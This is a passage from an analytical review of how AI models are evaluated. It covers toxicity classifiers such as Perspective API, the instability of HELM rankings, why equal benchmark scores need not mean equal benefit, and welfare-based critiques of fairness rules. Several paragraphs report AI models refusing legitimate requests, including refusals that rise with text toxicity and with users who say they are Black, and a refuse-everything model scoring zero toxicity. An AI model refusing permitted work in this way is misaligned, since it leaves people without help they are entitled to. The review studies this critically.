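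Two of the four models missed hateful statements about women more often than otherwise identical statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. They tended to describe the statements about women as personal dislike. All four models had balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless statements) above 95%, so a tester who checked only that figure would have missed the gap.

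Language models can also introduce errors that Perspective's critics were not looking for. Yue and Vance (2026), in *"You" Is Not Toxic*, compared models' labels with those of human raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 12% of harmless comments that did not contain "you" and 51% of those that used it or similar words at least four times. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku did not show the same bias in chatbot dialogues, where it could have been a serious problem for testing because chatbots constantly address the user.

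The classifiers are weaker outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) tested five open moderation systems in 11 languages and found that they were less accurate than native speakers in 51 of 55 cases. More capable systems did better in nine of the languages but remained close to guessing in Arabic and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet. Two of the three researchers work for the company Tuteliq.

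### When the classifier changes

A toxicity score can change while the model stays the same. Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time, which was reasonable because slurs and coded language change. But researchers could not choose a fixed version, and Jigsaw told them it could not announce every update.

*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023, more than two years after the original scoring. The number of prompts that Perspective labeled toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

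The researchers then rescored the outputs of the 37 models on HELM, which was about six months old. HELM's maintainers had scored each model when they added it, so the original scores came from different versions of the classifier. On HELM's main toxicity measure, 13 models' scores changed, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd because its score fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. Many models had similar scores, so a small change could move a model 12 places. This is a reason to distrust toxicity rankings even when the classifier stays fixed.

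Pozzobon and colleagues recommended that testers keep a set of texts and rescore it whenever they add a model to a benchmark. If those scores change, testers should rescore every earlier model too. Rescoring is possible only while the classifier is available.

### The end of Perspective API

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the shutdown to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate toxicity tool. Jigsaw stopped taking access requests in February 2026 and is not helping users move to a replacement. Once Perspective shuts down, HELM's published toxicity scores will be impossible to reproduce. Anyone adding a model will need a different classifier, and its scores will not be comparable with the old ones.

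Hartmann and colleagues argue that researchers should build and govern their own measuring tools instead of depending on a company's. They found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models and 29 that used it to filter training data. Using one classifier for both jobs is circular. If filtering with Perspective wrongly removes African American English from the training data, the resulting model can get a good Perspective score partly because it has learned to avoid the dialect.

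The obvious replacements for Perspective have similar weaknesses. Detoxify, an open classifier, was trained on Jigsaw's data, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma let testers write their own definition of harm, so scores depend on who writes the definition. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers with fixed versions. They have also published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts as a reference.

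Hartmann and colleagues' case for fixed versions is strong, given how far HELM's rankings moved. They also argue that Perspective was never fit for its central role in research. That claim is less convincing for large differences in average toxicity, because Welbl and colleagues' human raters ranked the models in largely the same order as Perspective did. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Perspective's faults are unusually visible because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better.

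### What a low rate is worth

Abusive text can hurt its reader and the group it describes. It can lower B_i, the difference the system makes to a person's life, so a low toxicity rate is evidence that one source of loss is small. If a cover-letter assistant writes a million letters, a fall in the true rate from 1% to 0.1% means 9,000 fewer abusive ones. An employment office would have good reason to reject a model that insulted its clients, and a toxicity test is an easy way to find such a model before it hurts anyone. But Liang and colleagues warn that rare toxic outputs can still do serious harm, so even a very low rate may not be reassuring.

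A toxicity rate near zero doesn't show whether anyone benefits. An inoffensive cover letter may win the applicant an interview, make no difference, or lose her the job by misstating her experience, and the toxicity score is the same in each case. The score also leaves out any losses to competing applicants.

A model that answers every request with "I can't help with that" would be useless but have a toxicity score of zero. It would get low accuracy scores in HELM on tasks with a correct answer, but RealToxicityPrompts has no correct answers. If a client asked for help writing a letter to explain a criminal conviction to an employer and the model refused, the refusal would slightly improve the model's toxicity score even though she was left without a letter.

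Language models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to rewrite hateful text in inoffensive language were more likely to refuse when the text was more toxic. A moderator using such a model to clean up comments would therefore tend to get less help with the more toxic ones. Refusal rates may also differ between groups of users. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, found that two open models refused more often when the user said he was Black. If a model refuses one group more often, its toxicity score for that group can improve while the group's members get less help.

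## What lies between a model's score and a person's benefit

HELM scores only qualities that testers can measure from prompts and completions, without assuming anything about how the developer built the model or about the system and setting around it. Liang and colleagues applied this rule to 32 desirable qualities, ranging from robustness and privacy to creativity and morality, and seven passed. Of the other 25, twelve depend on how the developer built the model or what is inside it, and 13 depend on what surrounds it. For example, reliability and security depend on the technical system around the model, while accessibility, legality and human oversight depend on the social context. Liang and colleagues made a few exceptions, such as reporting the environmental impact of training where developers had published figures, but none concerned how a model's users fare.

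A benchmark that leaves out the surrounding system and setting cannot measure who benefits, because a person's benefit, B_i, depends on their circumstances. Suppose one company puts a model into a free assistant for job seekers, and another puts the same model into software that helps recruiters reject applicants faster. HELM tests the model alone, so both products get the same scores. Any formula applied to those scores would give the same result for both, although one product may help applicants get interviews and the other may prevent them from getting some. Adding a hundred more scenarios of the same kind would not help, because the products would share those scores too.

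The original list of 32 qualities did not include benefit. Liang and colleagues drew the list from academic conferences and accept that asking a larger and more varied group might have improved it. But even if the public had put "leaves people better off" at the top, the rule for narrowing the list would have removed it.

HELM can compare 30 models on equal terms because it does not specify the price, the users or the institution. A tester who specified them would be evaluating one product among thousands. An employment office that has already chosen its clients, budget and purpose can use such a comparison to pick a model, but not to work out which clients will benefit.

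### The steps from a score to a benefit

A group's average benefit depends on how many of its members use the system and on what happens to the rest:

Average benefit = u × G + (1 − u) × N

Here u is the share of the group that uses the system, G is the average gain or loss to a user after paying for it, and N is the average gain or loss to a non-user. Accuracy affects G most directly, but even G depends on several other things.

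Access and price limit how many people can benefit from a model. In HELM's 2022 results, the three models with the best fairness scores were OpenAI's text-davinci-002, Microsoft and NVIDIA's TNLG v2, and a model from Anthropic. The last two were closed to the public at the time, so hardly anyone could benefit from using them, however well they scored on fairness. Subscription fees have a similar but smaller effect, because they exclude people who cannot afford them.

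Many people who could use a system don't. They may not have heard of it, may distrust it, or may work for an employer that forbids it. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, treat take-up as something to measure separately, for example by comparing countries. They also point out that people often use AI systems in ways the developer did not intend. A model's score on exam questions is weak evidence of how much it benefits users who mainly want company.

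How much a person gains from an AI system also depends on what they had before. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of underfunded schools that use AI learning tools to cover gaps in their teaching, even though it is doubtful how much the tools help pupils learn. A pupil at a richer school might use the same tool after a lesson with a teacher. If the tool answers both pupils' questions equally well, a fairness test will show no problem. But the richer pupil gets extra help from the tool, while the poorer pupil may have it instead of a teacher.

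A person's benefit also depends on how they respond to the system's answers. They may ignore a correct answer and gain nothing, or trust the system too much and be harmed more by a wrong one. Weidinger and colleagues describe experiments on this overreliance, as well as experiments that compare programmers working with an AI assistant to pairs of human programmers. Trials that give some people access to a system and withhold it from others measure the effect of using it more directly.

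People who use an AI system do not always keep the gains from it. Suppose a freelance translator uses one to finish twice as many pages a day, and her clients send her enough work to fill the time. If they keep paying the same rate per page, her income doubles. If they halve the rate, she earns what she did before and her clients keep the gain, though the model translates equally well in both cases.

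N is the hardest part of the formula to judge from a model's output, because it concerns people who don't use the model. Raman and colleagues discuss speech recognition, which makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. If a court uses it to produce transcripts, those errors can enter the official record and affect the outcome of a case. The person who loses may have had no say in whether the court used the system. Non-users also include people who live near the data centres that run the models and share a water supply with them.

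Raman and colleagues also warn about many organisations building on the same model. Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, a qualified applicant to all three has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being rejected by all of them. If they share a model that wrongly rejects the same people each time, the chance is 1 in 10. Applicants average 0.3 wrongful rejections in both cases, and a benchmark would measure the same error rate for each employer's screening, so neither figure shows how the rejections are distributed.

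### Equal scores with unequal benefits, and the reverse

Two invented examples show how far these steps can separate scores from benefits.

In the first example, a model answers questions about tax refunds equally accurately for two groups, A and B, of 100 people each. Everyone who uses it recovers $100 they would otherwise have missed. At first, a city library offers the system for free and pays five advisers, all members of B, to help visitors use it. Sixty people in each group use it. Later, the library drops the service, and a company sells the same system online for $20, advertising mainly to A. Seventy people in A and 10 in B buy it. The five advisers each lose $400 of work.

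| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Free: gains to users | 60 × $100 = $6,000 | 60 × $100 = $6,000 |
| Sold for $20: gains to users | 70 × $80 = $5,600 | 10 × $80 = $800 |
| Sold for $20: losses to advisers | $0 | 5 × $400 = $2,000 |
| Sold for $20: total | $5,600 | −$1,200 |

The sale turns an equal gain into a gain of $56 per person in A and a loss of $12 per person in B. In the formula, B's average is 0.1 × $80 for its users plus 0.9 × −$22.22 for everyone else. Accuracy, bias and toxicity don't change, because the model is the same. The company's owners also gain the $1,600 that the 80 buyers paid, less the cost of running the system. The table omits the owners and the taxpayers who funded the free version, and a full account would include both.

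In the second example, a model would do poorly on a fairness test because it answers questions about tenants' rights correctly 90% of the time for A and 75% for B. Before the model existed, members of A asked a lawyer they knew, who was right 88% of the time. Members of B relied on neighbours, who were right 30% of the time. If everyone switches to the model, A gets two more correct answers per 100 questions and B gets 45 more. A developer who withheld the model until it was equally accurate for both groups would be holding back both gains, including the much larger one for B.

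This result assumes that both groups ask the same number of questions and that a correct answer is worth as much to one person as to another. Either assumption may be false. A correct answer matters more to a tenant facing eviction than to one who is curious about her deposit. Still, the example shows that the group with the lower score can gain more. If B's neighbours had been right 73% of the time, both groups would have gained two points despite the 15-point gap in accuracy.

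Equal scores are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for equal benefit, as theorists have also shown in more general settings. But when two groups have the same alternatives and use a system in the same way, a gap in accuracy can determine who gains and who loses. Suppose both groups had previously relied on the same advice line, which was right 80% of the time. Switching to the system would then give A 10 more correct answers per 100 questions and B 5 fewer.

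An accuracy gap also shows that one group is missing a benefit it could have. In the tenants' rights example, B would gain another 15 correct answers per 100 questions if the developer made the system as accurate for B as for A. The developer could do this without changing the price or anyone's job, and it would be worth doing even though B already gains more than A. Finding such a gap requires a model-level test like HELM's measure of performance disparities.

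A large gap in scores is harder to dismiss than a small one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of AI research and use, describes a test of common-sense reasoning in Slovenian on which several leading models lost close to half their accuracy when the questions were in a regional dialect. Anyone who depends on that dialect would probably get much less out of those models. It would take a survey of speakers to find out how many people that is and whether they could easily switch to standard Slovenian.

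### Frameworks that separate the levels

Several research groups have proposed frameworks that separate tests of a model from evidence about people. The groups differ on where to draw the lines and who should gather the evidence.

In the simplest framework, Solaiman and colleagues separate the base system from society. The social side has five categories: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalisation and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment. They link every technical category, such as unequal performance, to at least one of these. An analyst can use these links to decide where to look, but not to predict how much inequality a 15-point gap in accuracy will cause.

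The two-part division also splits some steps in the chain. Financial cost counts as a property of the base system, which makes sense for the cost of training a model. But the company that sells a cover-letter assistant decides what a job seeker pays for it, and two companies can charge very different prices for access to the same model.

Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind divide the evaluation of AI systems into three layers. Capability tests examine the model and its components. Human interaction studies examine people using the model, including whether it works better for some users than for others. Systemic impact studies examine effects on the economy, institutions and the natural environment. This last layer includes how fairly benefits and risks are distributed and who captures the most value.

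Weidinger and colleagues took from safety engineering the idea that checking each part of a system doesn't show that the whole is safe. Engineers in industries that handled hazardous materials used to check each component for possible failures and treat those checks as an assessment of the whole system. This works when the process is tightly constrained, but fails when people and software interact freely, because harm can occur even when every component does what its designers intended. In Weidinger and colleagues' example, a capability test can show that a model often produces false statements. Whether anyone believes them depends on who is reading and how the product labels its output, and whether they damage public knowledge depends on factors such as the strength of fact-checking institutions.

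A capability test might show that a model writes good cover letters. A study of how people use the model could show whether job seekers send better letters when they have it. A study of the local job market could show whether more people find work or the same jobs go to different people.

Weidinger and colleagues call capability tests "critical, but insufficient" for judging safety. They think evaluators can start one layer before finishing another, and they expect findings at one layer to help predict findings at the next. For instance, if a system works worse for one group of users, that group may also do worse in society at large. This is a reasonable argument for running benchmarks early, although the prediction can fail, as it does for the tenants in group B. Weidinger and colleagues also admit that systemic effects are noisy and may stay unknown until after release. Until then, they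 suggest using forecasts and evidence from comparable technologies.

Raman and colleagues also distinguish three levels, which they call model, system and society. The system level covers what happens within an organisation when a recruiter, loan officer or judge acts on a model's output. The outcome depends on how sceptical that person is and how free she is to disagree. The society level covers the combined effect of many such decisions on the distribution of resources, opportunities and risks.

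Raman and colleagues start from the problem that researchers broadly agree fairness depends on context, but developers build general-purpose models for no particular context. They therefore decline to define a fair outcome, such as a hiring tool selecting members of different groups at similar rates. They are also sceptical about removing bias from the model itself. A model that cannot produce racist language might be no use to someone searching old property deeds for clauses that barred people of certain races from buying a home.

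Instead, they want companies to gather and share information, and they divide this work between providers and deployers. Providers make models available to others, as OpenAI and Anthropic do through paid access and Meta does by releasing its Llama models. Deployers put a model into a product or use it in their own work, as the payments company Klarna has done with a customer assistant built on OpenAI's models. A company can be both a provider and a deployer.

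Providers should study how their choices in building a model affect fairness later on, and disclose which deployers use their models and in what fields. Without that disclosure, nobody can tell whether a product discriminates because of the model or because of how another company adapted it, and each company can blame the other. Deployers should disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product stores and uses a person's history, and what people use it for.

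These disclosures also carry risks. Recording that a user is gay or not a citizen could expose her to surveillance, so Raman and colleagues want companies to collect only the data they need and let only auditors and public agencies see it. They also want to spare small companies heavy paperwork, and they accept that publishing information does not by itself make anyone act on it.

From the disclosures, an analyst would learn who uses a system and what for, which are early steps in the chain from score to benefit. The analyst would still not know what those people would have done without the system, whether it helped them, or what happened to the people who compete with them, because users' records don't contain this information.

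For this reason, Raman and colleagues recommend further evaluation. They classify evaluation methods by when they happen, whether the data are natural or artificial, and who does the work. In their scheme, developers run benchmarks before release on artificial data. Incident reporting differs on all three counts, because outsiders collect cases of harm from real use. In their view, benchmarks can mostly find disparities at the model level. Failures inside organisations, unequal access to services and lost jobs show up after release.

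Incident reports also miss some harms, because people can only report what they notice. An applicant who loses an interview to a rival with a better letter will probably never know that an AI system was involved. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024. Stanford HAI warns that the database is skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases. It also includes only harms and near misses, so even complete coverage would not show who benefited.

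### What researchers and developers measure

All three frameworks assign the question of who benefits mainly to evidence from use and from society. Most of the measuring happens elsewhere.

*Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of ethical qualities in AI systems from 257 computing papers. Fairness had by far the most, with 367, and 87.5% of those assessed only the model or its output. In contrast, 96.4% of the trust measures assessed how people interact with the output, mostly because researchers measure trust by asking or watching users.

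Beneficence, the principle of doing good, is the closest of the review's 11 principles to the question of who benefits, but it and six others together accounted for only about 10% of the measures. The review covers computing papers up to 2023, so it leaves out trials of AI systems run by economists and medical researchers. It is therefore better evidence of what designers of fairness tests tend to measure than of all that is known about who benefits.

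Weidinger and colleagues found the same imbalance when they gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of in October 2023. Few evaluations covered human interaction or systemic impact. Coverage was narrow even for how models represent social groups, a well-studied subject. Of 83 evaluations, 17% concerned stereotypes linking men and women to occupations, and the discrimination tests they examined left out characteristics such as social class. More studies of people have appeared since then, so the survey describes an earlier state of the field.

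Reuel and colleagues graded 186 release reports, which often left out a kind of impact entirely. The table shows how many of the reports had nothing on each kind. It also shows how many evaluations outsiders contributed in another 248 sources published after release. A source that tests several models counts once for each model.

| Kind of impact | Release reports with no evaluation | Evaluations by outsiders |
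|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Sensitive content, including toxicity | 50% | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 65% | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Working conditions of data labellers and moderators | 92% | 0 |

Outsiders evaluated sensitive content more than three times as often as unequal performance, although unequal performance bears more directly on who benefits. Some explanations come from Reuel and colleagues' ten interviews with developers. One interviewee said that sensitive content is easier to define and measure. Another said that companies concentrate on toxicity because it threatens their reputation, and saw less reputational risk in bias or unequal performance. A third said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics,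 or if regulation forces us".

The last row has a different cause. Outsiders can count a model's errors by prompting it, but only the developer can tell them what it paid the people who labelled the training data.

Outside evaluators also focus on well-known models. They mostly tested models from the United States, followed by Chinese ones, so there is less independent evidence about the lesser-known models that some people rely on.

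The figures can overstate the quality of developers' evaluations because Reuel and colleagues graded how much detail a report gave, not whether its method was sound. A report could earn full marks for a word-swapping dialect test like HELM's if it described the test thoroughly. Even full marks in every row would not cover inequality and other effects of deployment.

Even less information is available about what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclose 100 pieces of information about their main model. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14.

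Part of that fall comes from changes to the index. Only nine of the 100 items stayed the same, 55 were new, and Wan and colleagues made some of the rest stricter. The companies changed too, with Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI joining. Six of the 13 did not submit a report, so the researchers searched for the information themselves and may have missed some of it.

Even so, some of the decline appears to be real. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI all scored between 2 and 37 points lower than in 2024, so the newcomers cannot explain the whole drop. Some companies also stopped publishing information they had previously disclosed. In 2024, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not. The size of the decline is uncertain, and the low scores in 2025 are better evidence than the comparison between years.

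Outside the section on building the model, companies scored lowest on the information an analyst would need to work out who benefits. They disclosed on average 25% of the items about usage, such as how much people use the model, what for and in which countries. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Mistral and xAI, six of the 13 companies, disclosed none of these items. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model. Companies disclosed on average 29% of the seven items on impact, which include the number of users, the largest business customers and government contracts. OpenAI disclosed one of the seven.

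One of the impact items, worth one point out of 100, is whether the company has published an assessment of the benefits of deploying its model. The item's definition does not require the assessment to show how those benefits are divided, so a company could satisfy it by publishing an estimate of total productivity gains without saying who receives them.

A company can also score high on transparency while the public learns little about who uses its model. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, did best on usage and impact, yet both say they lack information about how their customers use their models. The index generally gives a company credit for admitting that it lacks a piece of information and naming who has it. Wan and colleagues sensibly reason that a developer cannot publish what it does not know.

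Deployers often have the missing information, as Raman and colleagues would expect. For the cover-letter assistant, the employment office can find out more easily than the model's developer which clients use it and how many interviews they get. To learn how many of those interviews were due to the assistant, the office would also have to follow similar clients who do not have it.

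## Why equal scores across groups need not make people better off

Researchers have studied the gap between equal scores and benefit most closely in systems that make decisions such as who gets a loan or a medical treatment. These decisions help or harm people directly, so theorists can state exactly what a fairness rule requires and work out how it affects them. Most of their results are mathematical and concern rules that designers impose on a system rather than benchmark scores. But a benchmark that rewards equality between groups gives developers a reason to adopt such rules.

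### Three definitions of equal treatment

The usual definitions use three facts about each person. G is the person's group. Y is 1 if "yes" would be the right decision, for example because the patient is ill or the borrower would repay, and 0 otherwise. D is the actual decision, 1 for yes and 0 for no. D ⊥ G means that D is statistically independent of G, so knowing someone's group does not help predict the decision.

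| Definition | In symbols | What a bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | D ⊥ G | Lend to the same share of each group |
| Equality of opportunity | D ⊥ G, given Y = 1 | Lend to the same share of each group's reliable borrowers |
| Equalized odds | D ⊥ G, given Y | Do that, and also lend to the same share of each group's unreliable borrowers |

Suppose 80 of 100 applicants in one group would repay a loan, and 40 of 100 in another. A bank that could predict repayment perfectly would lend to 80 people in the first group and 40 in the second, which would satisfy equality of opportunity and equalized odds but not statistical parity. A bank that chose half of each group by lottery would satisfy all three definitions, although many of its loans would go to people who would not repay them.

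HELM's performance disparity, the gap in accuracy between groups, is a loose relative of equalized odds, although the model makes no decision about anyone.

### From equal treatment to welfare

The economists Liang and Lu (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Social Welfare*, compare these definitions with an older approach, which judges a policy by how well off it leaves people. (Annie Liang is not the Liang who led HELM.) Their social welfare function is

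W = Σ_g p_g φ(U_g)

where p_g is group g's share of the population and U_g is the average utility of its members, a number for how well they fare. The function φ always rises with utility. If it is also concave, meaning that its curve flattens as utility rises, an extra unit counts for more when it goes to a group that has little.

This approach draws on the veil of ignorance, a thought experiment used by both the economist John Harsanyi and the philosopher John Rawls. Someone chooses between societies without knowing who they will be in them. If they dislike risk, they will avoid societies in which some people fare very badly. The shape of φ represents how much they dislike risk. If φ is a straight line, the result is utilitarianism, in which only average welfare matters. The more sharply φ curves, the closer the result is to the view of Rawls, who judged a society by how its worst-off members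 fare.

The choice of φ, which reflects a judgement about inequality, can change which policy scores higher. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two policies. One policy gives each group a utility of 10, and the other gives 1 to the first group and 25 to the second. The unequal policy has the higher total, 26 against 20. But with φ(u) = √u, the equal policy scores 3.16 and the unequal one scores (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The square root makes a small gain count five times as much for the group with 1 as for the group with 25. With φ(u) = u^0.8, which gives less extra weight to the worse-off group, the equal policy scores 6.3 and the unequal one scores 7.1.

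Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, use a similar comparison to criticise measures of equality alone. One model gives each of five people a benefit of 0.8. Another gives them 0.78, 0.9, 0.92, 1.1 and 1.3. The first is equal, but the second is better for four people and gives the fifth only 0.02 less. Anyone choosing a model without knowing which of the five people they will be would prefer the second, unless they cared almost exclusively about the worst-off person. A measure of equality alone also gives the same score to a model that gives everyone 0.8 and one that gives everyone 1.

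### A rule that breaks parity and helps both groups

Liang and Lu use a medical example to show how much the two approaches can differ. In a population of two equally large groups, 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 need a treatment. The doctor knows only which group a patient is in. A patient's utility is 1 if the doctor makes the right decision for them and 0 otherwise.

The policy that maximizes welfare treats everyone in group 1 and nobody in group 0. This is the right decision for 80% of each group, so both groups have a utility of 0.8. But the policy fails equalized odds completely, because ill people in group 1 always get the treatment and ill people in group 0 never do.

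The doctor can see only which group a patient belongs to, so to satisfy equalized odds the doctor must treat the same share, q, of both groups. Group 1 then has a utility of 0.2 + 0.6q and group 0 has 0.8 − 0.6q, so the average is 0.5 for any q.

| Policy | Group 1 | Group 0 | Average | Equalized odds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat group 1 only | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Treat everyone | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 | Yes |
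| Treat half of each group at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Treat nobody | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Yes |

The policy that violates the parity rule leaves the two groups equally well off, while two of the policies that satisfy it leave one group much better off than the other. A stronger dislike of inequality does not reconcile the approaches, because the unequal results of treating everyone or nobody score even worse under a more concave φ. Relaxing the parity rule does not help either, because the best policy has the largest possible gap in treatment rates and would fail any limit on that gap.

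Liang and Lu's example resembles real medical practice. Health services invite women but not men to routine breast screening because sex is a good guide to who needs it. A rule that gave men and women with undetected breast cancer the same chance of screening would either waste scans on men or miss cancers in women. But the conflict in the example depends on the doctor not knowing who needs treatment. A perfect diagnostic test would let the doctor treat exactly those people, which would satisfy equalized odds and raise both groups' utility to 1.

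Liang and Lu's Proposition 1 generalises the example. It compares a designer who maximises accuracy under a parity rule with one who maximises social welfare. For every such pair, there is some population for which they choose different policies. This holds for the three definitions above and a fourth, equal false positives, and for any measure of accuracy and any increasing, concave φ.

The proposition does not show that the designers always disagree. If 80% of both groups needed the treatment, treating everyone would maximise welfare and satisfy equalized odds. The proposition also does not show how often the designers would disagree in real populations. It applies only when the same decision suits some people and harms others. If everyone wanted a treatment and there was enough for all, the welfare designer would give it to everyone, which would satisfy every parity rule.

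### Stricter rules that cost both groups

In Liang and Lu's example, the parity rule lowers average utility, but one group can keep its 0.8. *Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) shows that making a parity rule stricter can leave both groups worse off.

Hu and Chen study a support vector machine, a classifier that draws a boundary through its data and labels people on one side positive and those on the other side negative. The designer sets a limit, ε, on how strongly the classifier may favour one group, so a smaller ε means a stricter rule. To make computation easier, the limit applies to the covariance between people's group and their distance from the boundary, which stands in for the gap between groups. They define a group's welfare as the share of its members who get a positive label, as if each positive label were a loan or a job.

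As the designer lowers ε, the boundary moves. Small movements often change nobody's label, so the classifier meets a stricter fairness rule while everyone's outcome stays the same. At certain points, however, the boundary passes someone and their label changes. Hu and Chen prove that in some cases this person's label goes from positive to negative and nobody's goes the other way. One group then loses a positive label, the other gains nothing, and the classifier fits its data less well. A series of such changes can lower the welfare of both groups.

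The gap between two groups can shrink even as both become worse off. A hypothetical lender approves 60% of men and 30% of women, a gap of 30 points. If it changes its rule and approves 50% of men and 25% of women, the gap falls to 25 points, but both groups get fewer loans.

Hu and Chen demonstrated the effect on the Adult dataset, a collection of US census records used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained the classifier with many values of ε, which sets how strict the fairness rule is, and tracked the share of men and of women it labelled positive. Neither share rose or fell steadily as the rule became stricter. Under some strict settings, both men and women got fewer positive labels than under looser ones. A designer who always preferred the classifier trained under the stricter rule would therefore sometimes violate the Pareto principle, under which a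 planner should choose an option if everyone prefers it.

Hu and Chen's demonstration depends on counting positive labels as welfare, which would make the best possible classifier one that labels everyone positive. But nobody gains when a program guesses their income, and a loan can ruin someone who cannot repay it. The result is convincing for goods that people want and can use, but it shows only that welfare losses can happen, not how common they are.

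Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, make a stronger claim about a related family of rules that define fairness in terms of cause and effect. One such rule considers only the applicants who would graduate if admitted, and requires a college to admit the same share of them from each racial group. They prove that these rules almost always lead to a policy that some alternative beats on both graduation and diversity. Anyone who values either goal, and does not object to the other, would prefer the alternative. "Almost always" is meant in a technical sense, in which exceptions exist but are vanishingly rare among all mathematically possible populations. Real populations might still be among the exceptions, or close enough for the loss to be small. One well-known rule in the family would require the college to admit every applicant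 with the same probability, whatever their qualifications.

Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, in *Designing equitable algorithms*, also argue that popular fairness constraints often worsen outcomes for people in marginalised groups. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, identifies cases where such constraints make certain subgroups significantly worse off.

### What happens after the decision

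A loan can help or harm its recipient, depending on whether they repay it. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, model this by following credit scores through one round of lending. A borrower's score rises if they repay and falls if they default, so the average change in a group's score is

Δμ = Σ_x π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with credit score x, τ(x) is the share of those people who get a loan, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a borrower who starts at x. If Δμ is negative, the lending policy has harmed the group on average.

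A small example shows how the result depends on the share of applicants who get loans. Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. A borrower then gains on average only if their chance of repaying is above two-thirds. In a disadvantaged group of 100 people, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 75% chance and 60 have a 50% chance. The bank lends to the safest applicants first.

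| Share of the group that gets a loan | Average change in the group's credit score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 |
| 40% | +14.25 |
| 60% | +6.75 |
| 80% | −0.75 |

If a bank loses four times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. Without a fairness rule, it lends to 20% of the disadvantaged group. A statistical parity rule that raised the rate to 40% would help the group, because the bank had been refusing people who would have gained from a loan. If the better-off group were large and the rule raised the rate to 60%, the disadvantaged group would do worse than with no rule. At 80%, the rule would lower the disadvantaged group's average credit score.

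Liu and colleagues prove that statistical parity and equality of opportunity can each raise, lower or leave unchanged a group's average credit score, and that neither is better in every setting. Equality of opportunity often makes a bank lend more cautiously, which can avoid harm that statistical parity causes, but it can also make the bank lend less to the disadvantaged group than it would for profit alone. In their model, a profit-maximising bank never lowers a group's average score, because they assume that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to raise the borrower's expected score. That assumption would fail for a lender that makes money from late fees.

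One of their results is that a parity rule is more likely to help a disadvantaged group if the bank underestimates how reliably that group repays and so lends it too little. This is a common worry about real lenders, so the harmful cases in the model are not a good reason to assume that parity rules usually do harm.

The researchers also simulated the policies using 301,536 real credit scores from 2003, and the results matched their theory. But the model estimated the changes in score, since nobody tested each rule by lending to these people. The model also covers only one round of lending and assumes that being refused a loan leaves a person's score unchanged.

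Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank could help a disadvantaged group more directly by choosing the lending rate that raises the group's average score the most, subject to a limit on lost profit. In the example above, that rate would be 40% if the bank could afford it. In *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022) developed a training method that keeps the probability of returning a classifier with unfair long-term effects below a level the user chooses. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) make reducing an existing disparity the goal, for example by choosing which career fairs an employer should attend to attract more women.

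These methods all need information about how decisions change people's lives. The survey *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) describes algorithms that estimate delayed effects from data collected after the decisions. A bank can collect such data by following its borrowers, but a fixed test set contains none.

### Inequality beyond the fairness rule

Liu and colleagues follow the people a system decides about. Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, also ask how a system changes inequality in the wider population. They distinguish a person's merit, which is whatever the decision-maker cares about (such as productivity, for an employer), from the outcome that matters to the person (such as income, for an applicant). Common fairness definitions require equal treatment of people with equal merit. In their view,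 these definitions allow any inequality that merit seems to justify, and don't cover inequality outside the system or within each group.

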